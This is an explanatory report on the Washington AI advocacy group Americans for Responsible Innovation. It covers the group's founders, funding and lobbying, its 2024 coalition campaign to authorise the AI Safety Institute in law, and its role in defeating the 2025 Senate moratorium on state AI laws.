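# Americans for Responsible Innovation and Its Place in Washington AI Policy

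## ARI, Eric Gastfriend and the groups around them

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit in Washington that lobbies the US Congress for legal safeguards on artificial intelligence. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a health-technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. It is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for nonprofits that may lobby without a fixed limit and do some election work. Donors cannot deduct their gifts, however. Many foundations and corporate matching schemes cannot give to a 501(c)(4), so groups like ARI draw on a fairly small pool of money.

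ARI launched publicly on 6 March 2024. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) divided the group's work into three areas. Current harms were already visible problems such as algorithmic bias and election interference. National security included export controls and the country's competitive position. Emerging risks were threats that have barely appeared and could change unpredictably as AI systems improve. The founders presented this breadth, and their promise to work with both parties, as advantages.

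### The two founders

Gastfriend came to AI policy from business. According to his official ARI biography, *Eric Gastfriend*, he co-founded the digital health company DynamiCare Health, was its chief executive and still sits on its board. He has a bachelor's degree from Brown University and an MBA from Harvard Business School. He has been ARI's executive director from the start.

Carson, ARI's president, served two terms in the House and then held senior civilian posts at the Pentagon. When he and Gastfriend started ARI, he was also president of the University of Tulsa, a job he left in May 2025 to lead ARI full time, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI*. Gastfriend probably handled most of the daily management during the roughly year and a half when Carson held both jobs, though that is an inference from titles and dates. Carson has since become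 the more visible of the two. He speaks for ARI against federal attempts to override state AI laws, and he co-founded Public First Action, a separate election group, with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart.

Gastfriend also has an election role, on a much smaller scale, as treasurer of ARI PAC, a political action committee that may give limited sums directly to candidates. ARI registered it in December 2024, according to ProPublica's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd. Political Action Committee (ARI PAC)*. ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which Gastfriend signed that June, lists $162,500 in contributions received since January and $107,000 given to candidates and other committees. The committee gave $1,000 each to Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican.

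### Donors and lobbying money

At the launch, the founders wrote that individuals who shared their concerns funded ARI and that industry did not. The current donor list, in ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, includes both founders and three organisations, Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving. Omidyar Network is the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

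ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and from outside the United States. Its listed donors fit that rule, and they also fit the launch letter if the letter meant that ARI took no industry money. But a reader in March 2024 would hardly have expected large philanthropies to become named backers, and ARI doesn't list how much each donor gave. The rule also doesn't cover personal donations from people who work at AI companies. One of the four donors who gave ARI PAC $5,000 each in the three weeks to 3 June 2026 worked at the AI developer Anthropic.

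ARI's lobbying spending is easier to trace, because federal law requires quarterly reports. For the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on lobbying and listed two lobbyists. Doug Calidas had been chief of staff to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam had been chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. They worked on AI governance in general and on the spending bill that funds the Commerce Department. That department includes the standards agency NIST, which houses the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body that ARI was then campaigning to establish in law.

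Legis1, a political-data platform, puts ARI's lobbying spending at $2.81 million from April 2024 to about the spring of 2026, but that total may count some money twice. Legis1 also lists $980,000 in fees to three outside lobbying firms. An organisation with its own lobbyists must include such fees in the expenses it reports, and the firms then report the same money as income. If Legis1 added the two together, the true total is nearer $1.83 million. That would mean ARI's spending stayed close to its 2024 pace of $230,000 a quarter, while the higher total would mean it grew by half or more.

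Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI and opposes most regulation of it, spent $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and another $1.49 million by August 2025, according to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* (Alamalhodaei, 2025). The 2024 total averages $450,000 a quarter, about twice what ARI declared that summer. Minkin, in *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*, counted $36 million in lobbying by eight large technology companies in the first half of 2025 alone. Those companies also lobby on taxes, trade and privacy, so the gap between them and ARI on AI is smaller than the totals suggest, but it is still very wide.

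### The charge against effective-altruist money

In October 2023, five months before ARI's launch, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to work out how giving can do the most good. Many people in the movement consider a catastrophe from advanced AI one of the gravest dangers. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation,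 a think tank whose experts were urging Congress to license advanced AI.

Critics told Politico that this money was steering Congress towards distant risks. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She and others also suspected that the favoured remedy, a licensing system, would suit particular companies. Large firms can meet licensing requirements most easily, and Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs on those rich companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz said he would put any return on his Anthropic stake into philanthropy.

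The grants and placements are well documented. The evidence that they influenced legislation is weaker, consisting largely of the critics' fears and job descriptions that include drafting bills. Several Senate offices insisted that their members made their own decisions.

ARI now takes money from the same philanthropy, so the charge applies to it too. ARI responds that it accepts no corporate funds and is "run fully independently of our donors". Its agenda is a better answer to the complaint about distant risks, because it has included bias and election interference from the start. Carson has also argued that the two sets of worries belong together. He told Roll Call that discrimination, dangers to children and students' over-reliance on chatbots weaken democratic institutions, and that weakened institutions will cope badly with "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers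 did not intend.

None of this fully resolves the concern about donors, because a funder can shape a field by choosing which groups get the money to grow, even if it leaves every grantee free to say what it likes.

### The industry campaign and the other groups

In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign against strict AI safety rules. IBM and Meta led the campaign, which also involved the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, several AI start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was far more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that tight rules would give America's lead to China.

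Politico credited the lobbying campaign with changing minds. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had declared himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023. A year later he was co-chair of the House task force on AI and wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, had talked with IBM and its allies for months and called licensing "the wrong path". The timing is consistent with Politico's account, but also with lawmakers learning more about the subject and finding the case for licensing underspecified. Lieu's question was fair whoever had prompted it, and it was becoming the standard question in Congress when ARI launched.

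Koch's network includes Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation and later quarrelled with ARI. Encode, which is closer to ARI, began as a student movement and works in state capitals and Washington. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Companies fund trade associations, such as the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and TechNet, to represent their shared interests. A similar group, Chamber of Progress, has OpenAI and Apple among its partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Large AI companies generally want one federal standard in place of many state laws, which requires preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.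 That puts the associations at odds with ARI on some questions, but they can still work together on others. In October 2024, ITI and ARI jointly led a coalition of more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits that asked Congress to write AISI into law, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. The next year, ARI fought the moratorium, a proposal with strong industry support to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

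By 2026 the contest had moved into elections. Leading the Future, an industry super PAC, raised $25 million in the first quarter, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), like ARI, was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress. It was the group most similar to ARI in form, but what it asked for differed the most from ARI's requests. Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP in June 2023, and by May 2025 it was nearly out of money. That month its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal that described its programme in unusual detail.

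CAIP wanted developers of the most advanced AI to undergo mandatory audits by private firms. A small new federal office would check the audits and could block the release of any model whose audit did not satisfy it. Its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, added several other powers:

- Developers and users who together caused a catastrophe would share liability, and private groups could sue once damage reached $1 billion.
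- The largest data centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check who their customers were.
- Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
- The government could act at once against an AI system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

CAIP published the bill in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later to rely more on private auditors, hoping to win over Republicans. It did not ask for a pause in AI development, because in Green-Lowe's experience talk of a pause drew blank stares and quickly ended meetings.

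Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings between CAIP and congressional offices. CAIP publicly endorsed about a dozen bills and persuaded three offices to accept edits to their drafts, but none of those three bills passed. More moderate measures, such as money for NIST to develop voluntary standards, were central to ARI's identity, and Green-Lowe thought ARI was better placed to advance them. CAIP would instead use its freedom to press for binding rules that few others would openly request.

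CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025, and Open Philanthropy was among the funders that turned it down. The group needed at least $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of May. Green-Lowe wrote that in 2024 several donors had each given a six-figure sum after a half-hour call. By his account, none of the funders that declined in 2025 offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some had lost faith in politics as a route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor investment.

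A former member of CAIP's staff later published a post-mortem that blames both the group and its funders. The writer says CAIP hired too fast, which left people in jobs that did not suit them and gaps in technical skill. Colleagues also disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. The writer gave these failings more weight after talking to people who knew the funders' thinking. On funding, the writer roughly estimates that less than 3 per cent of spending on AI safety goes to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 per cent. The writer argues that grantmakers employ far more academics than advocates and like quick, countable results, which a campaign for a law seldom produces. They also fear that clumsy lobbying could make AI safety partisan or lock in a bad law. The writer thought this fear was reasonable but led funders to set too high a standard.

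Both accounts come from people who worked at CAIP and wanted more money for advocacy, so the admissions of error are the more persuasive part. ARI's record also complicates the complaint about funders, who were evidently willing to pay for some kind of lobbying. ARI had the same tax status as CAIP, lobbied the same Congress, and received a large grant from Open Philanthropy. By mid-2025, according to the former staff member, it had the biggest team in the field.

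It is less clear what they were selecting for. ARI's lobbyists in 2024 were Senate veterans, while CAIP had begun with amateurs, and a preference for experience would explain much of the difference. But by 2025 CAIP had three people with at least ten years each on Capitol Hill, and its funding still collapsed. A preference for moderate bills would fit the facts about as well, and two organisations are too few to tell which explanation is right. According to the post-mortem, once CAIP had closed, no advocacy group was developing or promoting legislation as strong as CAIP's audit regime.

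## 2024: the campaign with industry for an AI Safety Institute law

In 2024 ARI's main aim in Congress was to write AISI into law. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer Robusto wrote for ARI, says the Commerce Department created the institute in late 2023 under powers it already held. No statute required AISI to exist, so a later commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. ARI campaigned for the law alongside many of the companies whose models AISI would test.

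### The letters

ARI sent the first letter on 23 April, jointly with BSA, a software trade association; the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks; the Federation of American Scientists; and the consumer group Public Knowledge. More than 80 organisations signed. The signatories asked the appropriations committees to meet a $48 million request for NIST's research account, which would help pay for its AI work, and objected to cuts in the previous budget (Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

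On 29 July 2024, ARI and the trade association ITI sent a letter asking the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees for a law authorising the AI Safety Institute. Senate Commerce voted on a bill to do this two days later. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) announced that the letter had more than 45 signers. In the announcement, Carson spoke for ARI and described the law as a way to strengthen the "already existing federal framework".

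The bill's sponsors used the letter immediately. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, quoted it at length and named two new cosponsors, Democrat Ben Ray Luján and Republican Roger Wicker, though that doesn't show that the letter persuaded either senator.

On 21 October, ITI and ARI wrote to the four party leaders in Congress. Each chamber had its own bill by then, and ITI and ARI urged the leaders to agree on a final text before the end of the year. The copy published by SIIA (2024), another software trade association, has 66 signatures. A month later, ARI joined SIIA, CAIP, Encode and several civil society groups in another letter, also published by SIIA (2024), asking Congress to finish all the bipartisan AI bills that committees had approved.

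### What the two bills would have done

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in April 2024. Obernolte and Lieu, of the House task force on AI, introduced H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, in September. The table is based on the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the committee versions, *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI.

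| | S. 4178 (Senate) | H.R. 9497 (House) |
|---|---|---|
| New body within NIST | AI Safety Institute, within 90 days | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, no deadline |
| Main work | Assess AI systems and help develop voluntary best practices | Advance the measurement of AI safety and develop voluntary standards |
| Test programme | Joint testbeds with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation; voluntary for AI vendors | None |
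| Specialist hires | Up to 30, until 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Money | No amount | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Expiry | Testbeds end after seven years | Whole section ends after six years |
| Enforcement power | None | None |

The Senate's testbeds would have been used to check models for serious hazards, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone make a biological weapon, but companies could have declined to take part. The committee version also contained an amendment from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Senate Commerce, that would have barred federal agencies from promoting certain ideas, such as that AI should be designed equitably.

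The House bill had a more consequential restriction, which barred federal and state authorities from regulating a company using information the company gave NIST under the bill. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky" because the government might learn of a danger through testing and then be unable to act on it.

Senate Commerce approved S. 4178 on 31 July, as Axios reported, after rejecting other Cruz amendments, including one to scrap President Biden's executive order on AI. House Science approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote on 11 September, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. ARI, CAIP, ITI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the House bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

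Neither bill reached a floor vote. Cantwell formally reported hers to the full Senate only on 18 December, as U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) records. The Congressional Budget Office sent its cost estimate for the House bill the same day. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

The bill more likely failed in the Senate from a lack of urgency than from opposition by the leadership, since Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was a cosponsor. AISI was already operating, as the October letter acknowledged, and most of its supporters would notice no immediate difference if the bill died.

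### Why rivals could sign the same letter

About 45 of the 66 October signers were companies, investment firms or trade associations, compared with about half of the signers in July. Google, Anthropic and the trade association TechNet had signed neither earlier letter, but they joined Meta and OpenAI in October. Several defence contractors and chipmakers also signed in October, but Nvidia did not. Andreessen Horowitz signed none of the three letters.

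Over the same months, the campaign lost some of its early supporters. The American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen had backed the April funding request, but neither signed the letters asking for a statute. The Future of Life Institute signed in April and July but not in October. Its criticism of the House bill may explain why, though it may also have failed to reply in time.

Three of the remaining safety groups wanted much more than the letter requested. Encode had co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that helped lead the April letter. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted the most, including permits for advanced AI, according to the *Release* on its model bill.

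These groups gave up nothing by signing, because the government would need people who could test advanced models before it could regulate them. The bills offered companies federal standards that could reassure customers, a place in the consortium advising the new body and more American influence over international standards, without requiring them to submit models. A company could therefore hope that voluntary testing would make regulation unnecessary, while CAIP could hope it was a first step towards regulation. The letters did not address that disagreement and were mostly about leadership, trust and innovation.

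The House bill was closer to what the companies hoped for, because its limit on using test information would have made it harder to base regulation on the new body's work. ARI and CAIP both endorsed it anyway. They may have thought a weak law was better than none, or expected to improve it when the two chambers negotiated.

### A mandatory rule divides the signers

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed mandatory reporting for AI developers, which tested how the same organisations would respond to a binding duty. Every quarter, developers would have to report on any training run planned for the next six months that would use more than 10^26 computing operations. Owners of the largest computing clusters would also have to report, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and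 Computing Clusters* (2024).

BIS would then ask each company about its safety tests and how it protected its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The company would have 30 days to answer and could face civil and criminal penalties for refusing, according to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* praised the rule's design and agreed with its purpose. SIIA (2024) warned that quarterly reports would significantly burden developers. Both groups signed the AISI letter that same month.

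In their comments, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself. Bullock found that Anthropic wanted reports twice a year and more time to answer questions, while OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could ask and how it could use the answers. Both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so the extra burden was probably small. A permit system would almost certainly have lost the support of far more of the October signers, who included IBM and Meta, both opponents of strict AI rules.

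Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), the sister organisation of Americans for Prosperity, asked BIS to withdraw the rule altogether. Its main argument was that the Defense Production Act, the Korean War-era law on which the rule relied, is meant for emergencies and that AI was not one. It also argued that reporting with no end date would discourage innovation, expose companies' confidential information and extend federal oversight into areas where the government had no clear authority.

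Bullock answered the legal argument by pointing out that the act lets the president collect information needed to administer it, and that Congress has defined "national defense" broadly enough to cover critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have also used the act well beyond weapons production, such as to supply California with natural gas in 2000–2001. Bullock conceded that critics could reasonably call the new use bad policy. This policy objection is the stronger part of the foundation's case, because earlier surveys under the act were mostly one-off studies of an industry, while this one would continue indefinitely and leave BIS largely free to choose its questions.

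ARI does not seem to have filed a comment on the rule. Its general position is fairly clear from its *Our Priorities*, which dates from 2025 or later and includes mandatory reporting for both the largest AI models and large data centres. Whether ARI thought the Defense Production Act was the right legal basis for the rule is unknown.

The Biden administration never made the rule final, and on his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump repealed the Biden AI order that had called for it. The foundation got the outcome it wanted, but the election is enough to explain that.

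Gastfriend's response to the repeal was mild. According to MacKenzie's *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, he said Trump still had a "strong foundation" for advancing AI policy and that the effect on agencies would depend on what the president told them next. He did not defend the reporting requirement in that statement.

### Two sets of advice for the new administration

On 14 March 2025, ARI and Americans for Prosperity both sent the White House advice on its planned AI Action Plan. Americans for Prosperity (2025) praised the repeal and called for a pause in new AI rules, a "learning period" for Congress and federal regulators. It cited as precedent a 1998 law that restricted internet taxes and that Congress made permanent in 2016. The group complained that states were already considering more than 800 AI proposals that year and that differing rules would raise costs and weaken competition,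 but it did not say whether the pause should also bind the states.

Americans for Prosperity preferred to punish harm from AI after it occurred, often under existing law, and to treat open and closed models alike. It also wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, and faster approval of energy projects.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) put AISI first, calling for the institute to keep the White House informed about dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and to test foreign models such as DeepSeek R1. It also proposed a binding requirement that needed no new law. Any federal contractor that developed the most advanced models would have to show that its systems had robust safeguards against helping to create weapons of mass destruction.

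The two groups agreed on some things. ARI also suggested sandboxes, for medical AI in federal health systems, and its later priorities include easier permits for data centres and power plants. They disagreed mainly about whether to act before harm occurs. Americans for Prosperity feared that rules based on worst cases would stifle useful experiments, while ARI thought some of those cases, such as an engineered pandemic, were too serious to address only after they had happened.

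In its March 2025 advice, Americans for Prosperity took no position on AISI or the bills to authorise it, and the foundation's announcement of its BIS comment did not mention them either. A group can oppose compulsory reporting without opposing a voluntary testing body, so this evidence is not enough to count Americans for Prosperity among the bills' opponents.

### AISI still without a statute in mid-2026

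AISI survived the repeal because it did not depend on Biden's order. In January 2025, Robusto predicted that the new administration would at least rename the institute, and cited the July coalition as evidence that it had wide support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill in February 2026, this time to authorise CAISI, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Obernolte introduced a new House bill in June, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called his bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100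 million but withdrew it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Nearly two years after the July letter, no law yet authorised the institute.

Obernolte and Lieu had also proposed authorising CAISI in a broader package, the American Leadership in AI Act. MacKenzie reports in *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill* that Carson welcomed the package but insisted that voluntary standards were no replacement for state laws. Many of ARI's partners from 2024 wanted federal law to override those state laws.

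### The "Responsible AI Champions"

In 2024 ARI also began publicly crediting lawmakers. It named Cantwell, Young, Michael McCaul and Don Beyer as that year's Responsible AI Champions, one Democrat and one Republican from each chamber. *ARI Recognizes 2024 Responsible AI Champions* (MacKenzie, 2024) explains why they were chosen.

Cantwell and Young earned their places mainly through S. 4178. ARI also credited Cantwell with bills on AI education (S. 4394) and training for small businesses (S. 4487). It credited Young with a bill for a public awareness campaign (S. 4596) and with his part in the Senate's AI policy roadmap.

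McCaul, a Texas Republican, had led the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315), which would have given BIS more power to control exports of advanced AI systems. He had also backed the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077) to give researchers shared computing power and data. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had helped introduce H.R. 9720. MacKenzie's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee* explained that the bill directed NIST to add AI flaws to its national vulnerability database and to study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed. ARI also mentioned that Beyer had enrolled in a master's programme on machine learning.

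Of these bills, only the ENFORCE Act could have placed significant new restrictions on AI companies, so the award suited ARI's cooperative campaign of 2024 better than its longer list of demands. Two of the winners, Young and Beyer, had already spoken that May at ARI's forum in the Capitol, which Carson moderated (Gastfriend, 2024, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Discuss AI Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation Forum*).

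For the award, ARI picked four members of Congress to praise, without grades or a published scoring method, and left the other 531 unrated. With a legislative scorecard, by contrast, a group usually chooses a set of votes, states how it wanted members to vote and grades everyone in the chamber. Voters can then compare their representative with others, and members who voted against the group's position get a bad mark.

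There is no sign that ARI has produced a graded scorecard, and its announcements and list of priorities do not contain one. Americans for Prosperity has what it calls a scorecard, and the website menu on its *Defense Production Act* page links to it. ARI would have struggled to grade members on AISI in 2024 because neither bill reached the floor, and the voice vote in the House Science Committee left no record of how each member voted.

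## 2025: the defeat of a ban on state AI laws

In 2025 ARI campaigned against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, while many of its partners from the AISI letters supported the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had proposed adding it to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The text exempted a few kinds of law, such as those that made AI easier to deploy, but offered no federal rules to replace the laws it blocked. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025).

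The Senate could not simply copy this text. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, and the Byrd Rule keeps provisions with little bearing on the budget out of such bills. Ted Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose money from a $42.5 billion broadband expansion programme. He later narrowed the condition to $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure. In its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), ARI warned that the moratorium's broad wording could wipe out many state laws on AI and other algorithms.

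### The 2024 coalition splits

Several signers of the October 2024 letter later lobbied for the moratorium. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) urged Senate leaders to keep its full ten-year term. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta also backed it, though most companies spoke through trade associations. One of those associations was INCOMPAS, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. TechNet applauded a shorter version that Cruz negotiated in the final week. When the Senate dropped the moratorium, the Center for Data Innovation called the vote a "major setback" in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025).

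The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which had led the April 2024 letter with ARI, was more guarded. Its *BSA Statement on Proposed 'Pause' on State AI Laws* (2025) described the pause as a response to a "worst-case scenario" of conflicting laws and called for national standards, but did not endorse the pause. ITI, ARI's partner on the next two letters, asked Trump and Congress that December for a national framework that would override state laws, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025).

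Groups outside the October coalition also supported the moratorium, including Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital association NVCA (2025) and two more technology associations, CCIA (2025) and NetChoice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and well over a hundred local and state chambers sent a letter supporting it.

They argued that differing state laws would form a patchwork too expensive for small firms to comply with. The Consumer Technology Association pointed to more than 1,000 state and local AI bills introduced that year, many of them inconsistent. It argued that such rules protect large incumbents, which can afford lawyers, and that states could still punish fraud or discrimination through laws that didn't single out AI. The Chamber added that one strict state can affect all the others, because companies prefer to build a single national product that meets the toughest rules.

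The Chamber's point about spillover is the best part of this case, because it explains why a state's AI law may concern other states. The count of 1,000 bills is less persuasive, because most bills never become law. The Markup, a newsroom now part of CalMatters, cited a Stanford count of 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted since 2016. The final Senate version would also have left much of the patchwork in place, because any state could have refused the money and kept its laws.

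The moratorium's opponents included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as nonprofits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* listed him with Encode and consumer groups. The Federation of American Scientists (2025), another 2024 signer, also urged Congress to reject the moratorium.

ARI's Responsible AI Champions disagreed as well. Maria Cantwell became the leading Democratic opponent of the moratorium. Todd Young saw it as a way to force Congress to write federal rules and apparently preferred a version that would end with Trump's term, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

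ARI did not reject all preemption. In MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, Carson said there was room to debate overriding a "targeted set" of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time. He objected that the moratorium covered too much and offered nothing in return. His position made a deal possible, in principle, with some of ARI's former partners, who also said they wanted a national framework. The two sides disagreed about whether the state laws should stay in force until Congress had written one.

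### What ARI did, and with whom

In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) sent Congress a letter asking it to drop the moratorium. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democratic senator from South Dakota. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* says ARI coordinated the letter. The Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names ARI as one of several organisers, alongside Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the coalition itself. The coalition's account is probably more accurate, because ARI later wrote only that it had "helped to organize" the legislators.

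ARI also gathered petitions with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, two groups critical of large technology companies. The three groups collected more than 25,000 in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. They also coordinated a wider drive with Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, and it had passed 60,000 by 17 June, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). That total probably includes the 25,000.

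On 26 June ARI hosted an online press conference with eight Republican state lawmakers from six states. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had worked at Google for five years, called a decade "a lifetime in technology". Guffey warned that children would die if states could not regulate AI, and cited a Florida teenager who had killed himself after heavy use of an AI companion. He also said that if the moratorium passed, he would pass AI rules simply to challenge it in court.

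The choice of speakers made sense because Senate Democrats already opposed the moratorium, and ARI needed to give Republican senators a reason to break with their leaders. Republican legislators from the senators' own states could do that better than a Washington nonprofit.

ARI's last joint effort was a letter from more than 130 groups on 30 June, the day before the vote. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI headed the list of signatories, and many of the others were parents' groups or campaigns against child exploitation. Carson and Satya Thallam spoke for ARI during the campaign. ARI did not quote Gastfriend in any of its announcements about the moratorium, and what he did in private is unknown.

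### The last days in the Senate

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, opponents needed four Republican votes, because an amendment fails on a tie. On 25 June, Bloomberg Government found at least four Republicans with reservations. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to strip the moratorium from the bill. Rick Scott of Florida said states should be free to innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long" but made no firm commitment.

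The broadband condition made matters worse for Cruz by giving senators who cared little about AI a reason to worry about rural internet access. Axios reported that groups quickly warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion, not only of the new $500 million. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the Byrd Rule, then asked Cruz's committee to make clear that only the new money was at stake.

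Trying to win back Blackburn, Cruz agreed with her on 29 June to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn also thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act in Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

The exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law written to deal with AI would almost always burden AI more than other technology, so this condition could cancel the exemption. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis of the problem that night, and advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders on Monday. More than 130 groups made the same argument in their letter. In a statement quoted in the Senate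 Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, ARI also warned that even the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices without consent, was at risk. The act was a particularly good example to raise with Blackburn because she had cited it throughout.

Conservative activists were pressing her at the same time. Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump adviser, and Mike Davis, a lawyer and activist, reportedly called her office. Davis said he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

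Cruz would not remove the condition, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night. She joined Cantwell on an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on Tuesday 1 July.

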